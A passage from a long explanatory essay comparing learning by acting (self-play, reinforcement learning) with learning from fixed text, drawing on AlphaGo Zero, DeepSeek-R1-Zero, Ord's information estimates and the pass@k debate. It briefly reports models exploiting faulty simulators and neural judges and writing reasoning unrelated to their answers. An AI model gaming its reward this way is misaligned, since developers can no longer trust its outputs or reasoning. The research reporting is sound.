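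Gwern's claim is therefore too strong. Self-play fills the gaps in a program's knowledge that matter against an opponent like itself, but it can leave other large gaps. Ladders are a milder example. AlphaGo Zero did learn to handle them through exploration, as Gwern would expect, but surprisingly late, given that they are among the first things human beginners learn. KataGo's developers gave their program a special input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

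However, the adversary that found KataGo's weakness also learned by acting. Thousands of people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their adversary did. An agent trained to beat itself explores very different positions from one trained to find KataGo's mistakes. AlphaStar's league used both kinds of opponent, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may produce more robust players but require more computing.

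### What games supply

Board games have several features that make self-play work, and few other tasks have all of them.

The rules of Go are exact and complete, so AlphaGo Zero could simulate any move and get the true next position. Its search could misjudge how good a move was, but not what the move would do. MuZero shows that a program can learn to predict the effects of moves for itself, but it trained on real games, which easily corrected its predictions. A chemist's model of how a new compound will behave in the body can be corrected only by further experiments.

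AlphaGo Zero could begin by playing random moves because a lost game used only some electricity and it could then start another. Trying random actions with a real car or a real patient would be unacceptable because people could be hurt.

The rules of a game also determine a clear winner, without anyone's opinion. People disagree about what makes a good history book or a well-run school, and any number a computer can calculate will measure only part of that quality.

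Finally, self-play gives the player an opponent of equal strength, so the difficulty rises automatically as the player improves. A program that designs bridges has no opponent, so someone has to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

The interests of the two players must also be directly opposed. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) illustrates this with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The logical reply is to accept any amount above zero, and two copies of a program could settle on that. But people often reject unfair offers, so a program that had practised only with itself would do badly with them. It would need human data, because success depends partly on how people behave.

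Self-play can also work when players have incomplete information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. The agent was first in all ten weekly rankings published while it was playing, and it significantly outperformed each of the two strongest human players. The game still has exact rules and a clear winner, and it can be restarted without consequences.

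### From games to the world

Silver and Sutton think the lesson of these programs applies well beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they acknowledge that the game-playing agents solved closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended ones. They propose agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience and get their rewards from measurements of the world. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's feedback would help determine how much each measurement counts.

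This proposal only partly solves the lack of a clear winner, because a measure such as hours of sleep can also rise when a person is ill. It does less to solve the lack of exact rules and free restarts. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton give as an example, practised by writing proofs that a program checked. Proof checking has exact rules, free restarts and a definite result, so AlphaProof shows that the method extends beyond games to other tasks with these features. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for fitness or medicine.

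Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the idea. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first investment round ever in Europe, and that it intends to reach superintelligence through RL. Three of the six senior people it has since recruited worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much learning a difficult game can depend on human data. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the RL work on AlphaStar and will do the same at Ineffable.

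Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two argue that synthetic (computer-generated) data is "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs continual updating from real experience.

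If they are right, AlphaZero is a poor guide to learning outside games. All its training data came from a simulator, which did no harm because a chess simulator can reproduce the game exactly. A simulation of a factory or a patient will contain errors, and a system trained in it can learn plans that work only because of those errors, as the offline agents did with their faulty world models. Sutton's objection therefore supports learning from action but also undermines the best-known evidence for it.

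Real experience is also slow. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a one-hour trial in the real world, a single agent would have needed about 560 years. A company with ten million users could run that many trials in an afternoon, but it would be testing an untrained system on its customers. It would have good reason to train the system on existing human data first, as was done with AlphaStar.

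## Why did language models learn so much from fixed text?

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the 2016 argument. In pretraining, a network learns from a huge fixed collection of text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It doesn't choose the text, and it can't test anything. Yet this passive method produced the broadest learners anyone had built, with some knowledge of almost every subject people write about.

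A network can learn so much from predicting text because what people write depends on so many other things. It will predict the last line of a worked physics problem better if it can do the physics, and a character's reply in a detective story better if it tracks what the character knows. Training compares each prediction with the actual next token, so nobody has to label anything.

For several years, most progress came from more pretraining on fixed text. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that much of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from using about a million times as much compute for pretraining.

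### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak concluded from this in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) that a pretrained model can add intelligence to a person, or to another AI system, much as a forklift adds strength. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The forklift has no goals, and anyone can drive it.

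Barak's main evidence is how compute is divided between prediction and other uses. For an automated stock trader built on GPT-4, he estimated that 99.9% of the compute went into predicting text and the rest into fine-tuning, RL from human feedback and prompting. He assumed that intelligence grows with the compute that goes into a model, so most of the trader's intelligence would come from predicting text, which involves no action. He also argued that nobody could give a model trillions of training steps by having it act and wait for a reward.

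Barak accepted that people would build agents and find them useful. His argument is about where agents get their abilities, so it challenges the claim that agents learn better. If he is right, a tool and an agent built on the same pretrained model will know nearly the same things.

### How much compute now goes into RL

Barak's figure describes the models of 2023. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training. This began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through RL to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

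These models also cast doubt on Barak's assumption that a small share of the compute can add only a small share of the intelligence. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $2 million of reasoning training could replace $180 million of pretraining. The saving varies by benchmark.

The amount of RL compute relative to pretraining varies widely between models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that RL for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. The figure is under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But those two models were first trained to copy reasoning written by other models, so they got some of the benefit of RL indirectly.

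By July 2025, at least one company seems to have spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) describes a chart from xAI suggesting that this was true of Grok 4. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

The clearest reports from 2026 are about Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and used more compute after pretraining than during it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the compute for the next version, Composer 2, went into the base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60% lower spend* describes a launch graphic that puts the base model's share at about 15% for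 Composer 2.5, released in May 2026.

The figures for Composer 2 and 2.5 don't show RL's share on its own, because Cursor also continued the pretraining, mostly on code. Specialist coding models may also be atypical. Still, 99.9% is clearly out of date for models like these.

Pretraining remains important even when it uses a smaller share of the compute. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same brief fine-tuning and RL. The better a version was at predicting code after pretraining, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of RL steps. Three versions of one model are not much evidence, but the result suggests that RL builds on what a model has already learned from passive prediction.

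### Text as a record of what agents did

Gwern argues that language models learned so much from fixed text because agents wrote it. People write to persuade, explain, plan and solve problems, so a model that predicts their writing learns to do the same. On this view, a language model is an agent trained offline by imitation. Gwern cites as evidence how quickly people turned these models into systems that browse the web and run code.

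Pretraining is mathematically a form of imitation learning if the text so far is treated as the situation and the next token as the expert's action. Specifically, it is behaviour cloning with the log loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Decision Transformer* says a model has to simulate goal-directed people to predict them well, but still expects such a model to be less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own outputs.

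RL on language models also looks a lot like supervised learning, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains. When a model learns to predict an answer y to a question x, each training step moves its parameters in the direction

∇ log p(y | x),

which makes y more likely. In the simplest form of RL with a reward R of 1 or 0, the direction is

R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x).

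A correct answer therefore has the same effect as a training example, and a wrong one has no effect. The difference is that y comes from a dataset in supervised learning and from the model being trained in RL.

The learning argument depends on this difference in who produces the data. If pretraining counts as RL because agents wrote the text, the drug company's predictor must be an agent too, since it learned from records of compounds that chemists chose and doctors tested. That definition would leave almost no tools to compare agents with, as would Gwern's suggestion that Google Maps might be a "secret agent".

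Someone still has to act to produce the information, but it doesn't have to be the model. A model can learn the boiling point of tungsten from text only because someone else measured it.

Text also covers a much wider range of situations than most records of expert behaviour. Ross and colleagues trained their racing program only on good laps, so it never learned to recover from a mistake. The web includes failed experiments, broken code with corrections, and bad arguments with replies. But it can't include results that nobody has obtained, and it has few examples of the mistakes a particular model makes when it acts on its own.

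### Information per token

Ord's essay gives another reason why pretraining teaches so much, based on how much information each method provides for the compute it uses. If a model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, seeing that token provides

log₂(1/q) bits.

A token carries 1 bit of information if the model gave it a one in two chance, and 3 bits if the chance was one in eight.

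Models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 have vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, each one in the training text would provide about 16 bits of information, which is Ord's upper limit for pretraining. The figure falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is. Ord estimates that it falls to about 3 bits late in training, when the model can also use the context.

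He checks this estimate against the size of GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, the network has room for about 3 bits per token. This makes the estimate plausible, though it doesn't show that the network stores that much.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a model may write thousands of tokens before it learns anything about how it did. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

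H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01 a success would provide 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure provides 0.0145 bits, because the model was going to fail anyway. The average is

0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Someone who simply shows the model the right answer gives it far more information when it is doing badly:

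| Chance that the model gets the answer right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

This helps explain why developers start with pretraining. An untrained network guessing among 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 tries on average to find a particular token, and about 10⁵⁰ to find a particular ten-token answer. Pretraining makes the network succeed often enough for RL to have some successes to reinforce, as copying human games did for AlphaStar.

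An RL developer also has to keep the tasks hard enough, because the yield falls again as p approaches 100%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones.

The gap is much larger per token because each attempt is long. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable guess for the length of an attempt by an early reasoning model. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. If a 10,000-token attempt yields at most 1 bit, the model learns at most 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the 3 bits per token from pretraining. With a 1% success rate, it would learn about 0.000008 bits per token.

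Longer tasks provide even less information per token. In tests by the research group METR, OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens on each task. Training on such tasks would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token.

Given these figures, Barak's argument partly holds despite the change in compute shares. Even if a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, nearly all the information may still come from pretraining, because so much of the RL compute goes to writing attempts. How strongly this supports Barak's argument depends on whether information from RL and information from pretraining are equally useful.

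### What the information is worth

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a method with a higher limit doesn't necessarily teach more in practice. He also points out that much of the information in text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Whether an attempt succeeded, by contrast, is nearly always relevant to the task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues showed how little a model sometimes needs to change. They used RL to train a language model with about 7 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems, but allowed only 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, 13 numbers gave 83%. (Another table in the paper, with a baseline from earlier work, has the same model at 88.2%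 before training, so the true gain may be smaller.)

Their explanation is that a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, like the choice of wording, and supervised learning trains the model to reproduce all of it. Rewards contain less information, but all of it is about whether the answer was right. The result also supports Barak's view. Since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, the model must already have had nearly all the knowledge it used. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems.

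Ord's comparison is also limited because the 1-bit ceiling comes from the pass-or-fail reward, not from acting itself. A coding agent sees error messages, test results and file contents, but training that uses only the final result makes little use of this information. The world models in Chen and colleagues' experiments learned to predict the result of each action, so they could learn something at every step.

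Developers have begun to use more of this information to train language models. Suppose Cursor's Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist during an attempt with hundreds of tool calls. The error hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary RL does little to correct it. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

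Such feedback can apply to every token, so a longer attempt can provide more information. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a related method, reports that this kind of training reaches the same performance as RL with only a final reward in 10 to 100 times fewer steps. An agent could therefore learn much more from each attempt than Ord's figures allow.

### How well RL scales

Ord also tried to measure the returns to RL by comparing RL compute with inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, mostly to write longer chains of reasoning. He used two graphs from OpenAI that showed how its first reasoning model, o1, scored on a mathematics competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

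The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that RL compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's graph for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

He compared RL with pretraining using earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. By these estimates, RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to improve a model as much as each 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between successive GPT models did.

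Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL stopped providing gains for little extra compute.

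The low information yield can't fully explain these poor returns. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, a 100-fold increase in compute would still help RL as much as it helps pretraining. For RL's returns to fall faster than pretraining's, RL must become less efficient as training goes on. This can happen when models learn to write longer chains of reasoning. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

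Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely with longer reasoning. But it is cautious about his 10,000-fold figure, because he read the slopes from a few points on graphs that reveal little about how OpenAI trained the models. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If the RL slope on Ord's graphs doubled, matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more.

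Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and that methods have probably improved a lot since. Cursor's Composer 1.5 gives some support to this view, since it kept improving on the company's own coding tests as its RL compute passed its pretraining compute. But Cursor didn't publish a comparison with using the same compute for more pretraining, so Ord's estimate could still be too high or too low.

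### Breadth and depth

Ord explains that RL succeeds despite its low yield because it makes models very good at particular tasks, whereas pretraining gives them a broad range of abilities. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind. Ord therefore predicts that as RL takes over, models will keep improving at the tasks they practise but will less often gain unexpected abilities at other tasks.

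Some evidence from 2026 fits the hypothesis. Cursor says specialising entirely in coding let Composer 2 compete with the best models at a lower cost. However, Composer 2's extra pretraining was also mostly on code, so RL wasn't the only source of the specialisation. Composer 2.5 surprised its makers, though only in ways close to its training. In one task it had to rewrite a deleted function, and it recovered part of the original by working out the format of a leftover cache file.

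Other findings suggest that RL isn't inherently narrow. Morris and colleagues cite research in which RL generalized to new kinds of problems better than supervised fine-tuning and caused models to forget less of what they already knew. Passive learning can be narrow too. Ruoss and colleagues trained a Transformer passively on chess, and it can only play chess.

So the breadth of language models probably comes more from the variety of the text than from learning passively. RL might teach a broader range of skills if its tasks were more varied, and Epoch AI reports that much of the recent effort has gone into new domains beyond mathematics and coding. But people had already written the text for their own reasons, while a person or another model has to create each kind of RL task and a way to score it.

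## What does training on outcomes add to a language model?

A pretrained language model picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. RL with verifiable rewards uses this variation. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

### One step of training

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right. The checker compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward r̄ is 0.25, and the standard deviation σ is 0.433. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then gives attempt i an advantage of

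Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Each correct attempt gets 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x),

where x is the problem and yᵢ is the text of attempt i. Every token in the two correct attempts becomes more likely, and every token in the six wrong ones becomes less likely. (The full method also limits how far the model can move at once.) Zoph and Le's controller learned in much the same way, except that they compared each result with a running average instead of the average for the group.

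If only one of the eight attempts is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With this basic form of the method, a model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves.

The checker scores only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets full credit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained this way may write steps that nobody can verify, or that have little effect on its answer. On some tasks, such as advanced geometry, training did tend to produce concrete calculations that could be verified and that mattered to the answer.

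### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration of the method, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that was trained by RL without any worked solutions. The model was prompted to write out its reasoning and then an answer. Its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

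On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. Guo and colleagues had left out worked solutions because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People often omit checking and false starts when they write up an answer.

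However, the model had already learned a great deal from people. Its pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this pretraining is why it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. If its success rate had been 15.6% on every training problem, about 93% of the groups of 16 attempts would have included at least one success. Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore more like AlphaStar, which also learned from human data before RL, than like AlphaGo Zero.

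### New abilities or greater reliability?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

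1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 21% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

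Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

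A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The trained model had done so for 23 of its 25. Results were similar in coding, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a program has to pass a set of tests.

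They concluded that current RL methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrow the range of problems it can solve. If this is right, reasoning models give the learning argument little support, because RL would mostly bring out what the model had already learned passively.

### What success in many attempts measures

Much of the dispute is about whether pass@k for large k is a good measure of what a model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this concern by checking solutions by hand, but they covered few AIME problems. The base model had a sound solution for five of the six hard ones they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

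The measure also has limited practical use for someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is correct. But a user with a proof checker or a good set of tests may need only one correct answer in 256, and for that user a model that has lost its rarer solutions is worse.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Suppose it solves a problem once in eight attempts and that this is its true success rate. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is then

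(7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

More training on this problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the kinds of solution it already produces most often, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. So training for too long causes part of the decline.

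The average also hides gains and losses on individual problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked these and found that during ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number.

The 2026 paper *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* questions the distinction between learning new skills and improving existing ones. It points out that the chance of solving a long problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve the long problem about once in 13 attempts. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even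 though it has learned no new kind of step.

The same figures can support either view. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through RL on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try, and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 tries. They take this as evidence that the knowledge was already there, since the base model could solve nearly every problem within 256 tries. But RL still raised the 256-try accuracy, whereas Yue and colleagues usually saw it fall behind the base model's. In a more informative test, Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout training, so RL didn't seem to give the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes. However,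 the model was small and improved only slightly.

### Problems the base model never solves

A clearer test uses problems that a model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colours on a tape. It uses a new programming language and new puzzles. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never wrote a fully correct program, even with 128 attempts.

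Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward didn't improve the model, because every attempt failed and so every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests that its program passed. It improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, still hardly ever passing all the tests. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For roughly another 450 steps the model barely improved. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family of puzzles, including test puzzles it hadn't trained on.

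This is good evidence that RL can create an ability, at least by Yue and colleagues' measure. It also shows that learning can depend heavily on the reward. The researchers had to write tests that gave partial credit, so that the model could learn which failures were closer to success. In related experiments, the new skills carried over to harder versions of a task and to combinations of familiar tasks, but much less to problems that needed a different approach. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier 2025 project that extended what a model could solve on a set of letter puzzles where the base model did badly.

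A second way to deal with problems a model can't solve is to give it a little help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. The model trained on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then went through ordinary RL. The researchers repeated this process three times. Across five models, it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The models may have learned the new methods largely from the teacher, so the result is better evidence for combining examples with RL than for RL alone.

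Chen, Zheng and colleagues used no teacher. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not compare rewards with the group average, so when all eight attempts at a problem failed, the model could still learn by making those attempts less likely. They also stopped training on problems that the model already solved fairly often. Their method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose by 9 to 13 points and pass@256 was almost unchanged from the base model. Ordinary RL had lowered pass@256 by more than 8 points on both.

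So Yue and colleagues seem to be right about the usual training method, which uses a pass-or-fail reward and a handful of attempts per problem, but their finding isn't a general limit on learning from outcomes. They themselves suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

### Learning from examples and learning from outcomes

RL might also change how well a model's skills transfer. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues a pretrained model's training on examples of good answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training a model under one set of rules and testing it under another.

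In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. In the navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and then has to use "left" and "right" instead. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

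| Test under the new rule | Before | After more examples | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.)

Further training on examples left the model almost unable to follow the new navigation rule. All its examples used compass directions, so it presumably learned to produce those whatever the prompt asked for. RL improved every score, though only by three or four points in the card game. The gain was larger when the rules stayed the same and the surroundings changed. A model trained by RL on routes in New York improved from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities.

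But RL worked only after the model had been fine-tuned on examples. When Chu and colleagues skipped that step, every RL run failed because the model's answers were too rambling for the checker to score. RL also couldn't fix a model that had trained on examples for too long. In the card game, much of the benefit came from letting the model try again after the checker commented on its answer. Accuracy under the new rule improved by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

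Later work qualifies the claim in the paper's title. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares RL with fine-tuning on questions about cause and effect. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, RL generalised better on questions about correlations and interventions. With 3 billion parameters it did worse than fine-tuning, apparently because the model's initial reasoning was too poor. RL also did worse at every size when the models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different.

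*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives training data a larger role in explaining RL's advantage. It notes that fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's answers can match or beat RL on reasoning, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the remaining gap. The RL algorithm GRPO does some of this filtering automatically, because problems that the model always or never solves have no effect on its training.

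*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through RL and through fine-tuning on examples. When both methods reached a similar standard on the new task, RL did less damage to the models' earlier abilities. There are usually many ways to do a task well, and RL tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour because it reinforces answers the model already gives sometimes. A set of examples may pull the model towards a very different style of answer. Forgetting closely followed how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. In a small artificial task, the researchers could construct the set of correct examples closest to the original model, and fine-tuning on those caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from training on answers close to the model's original ones,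 which a well-chosen fixed dataset could also provide.

### Why checking helps

In theory, a model that trains on its own output seems to have no source of new information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined a case where this is strictly true.

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts using people's comparisons of pairs of summaries. In the offline method, the model learns directly from the comparisons to favour the summaries that people preferred. In the online method, a second network first learns from the same comparisons to rank summaries. The model then writes 25 new summaries of each post, the second network ranks them, and the model learns to favour the one ranked best over the one ranked worst. Because the second network is trained only on the original comparisons, its rankings can lose information about people's preferences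 but can't add any, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Swamy and colleagues also proved that under idealised conditions the two methods produce the same model.

In practice, the online method did better. Swamy and colleagues used the same starting model, data and training algorithm for both methods, and had another language model, GPT-4o, judge the results. The online method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts in online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra examples make training easier even if they contain nothing new.

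The remaining explanation is that checking is easier than generating. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. If a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, a network needs fewer examples to learn to recognise one. The online method first trains a network to recognise good summaries, then uses computation to find a model whose summaries that network rates highly. The offline method has to learn to write good summaries directly from the same limited data.

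Swamy and colleagues found that a judge much smaller than the writer could pick the best of several summaries almost as well as a judge the same size as the writer, which suggests that judging is simpler than writing. They also predicted that the online advantage should disappear if judging were as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways.

- **Making writing easier.** They limited summaries to two words. The online method's advantage shrank to about 1 point.
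- **Making judging harder.** They scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with one particular summary written by a person. To judge well, a network would in effect have to know that summary, and if it knew it, it could simply write it out. The online method gave no improvement.

This explanation concerns how efficiently a model uses limited data. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons. AlphaGo Zero got the same kind of benefit from search.

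Unlike their judge, a verifiable reward comes from a checker outside the model, so it can add information. An answer key contains results that people worked out earlier. A proof checker or a set of software tests applies fixed rules to whatever the model writes, however unusual the approach. A laboratory instrument can return a fact that nobody knew.

The checker also has to be hard to exploit, because the model trains against it millions of times. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models learned to take advantage of the networks' weaknesses. For tasks without a dependable checker, such as writing, they relied on human examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

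### Models that set their own problems

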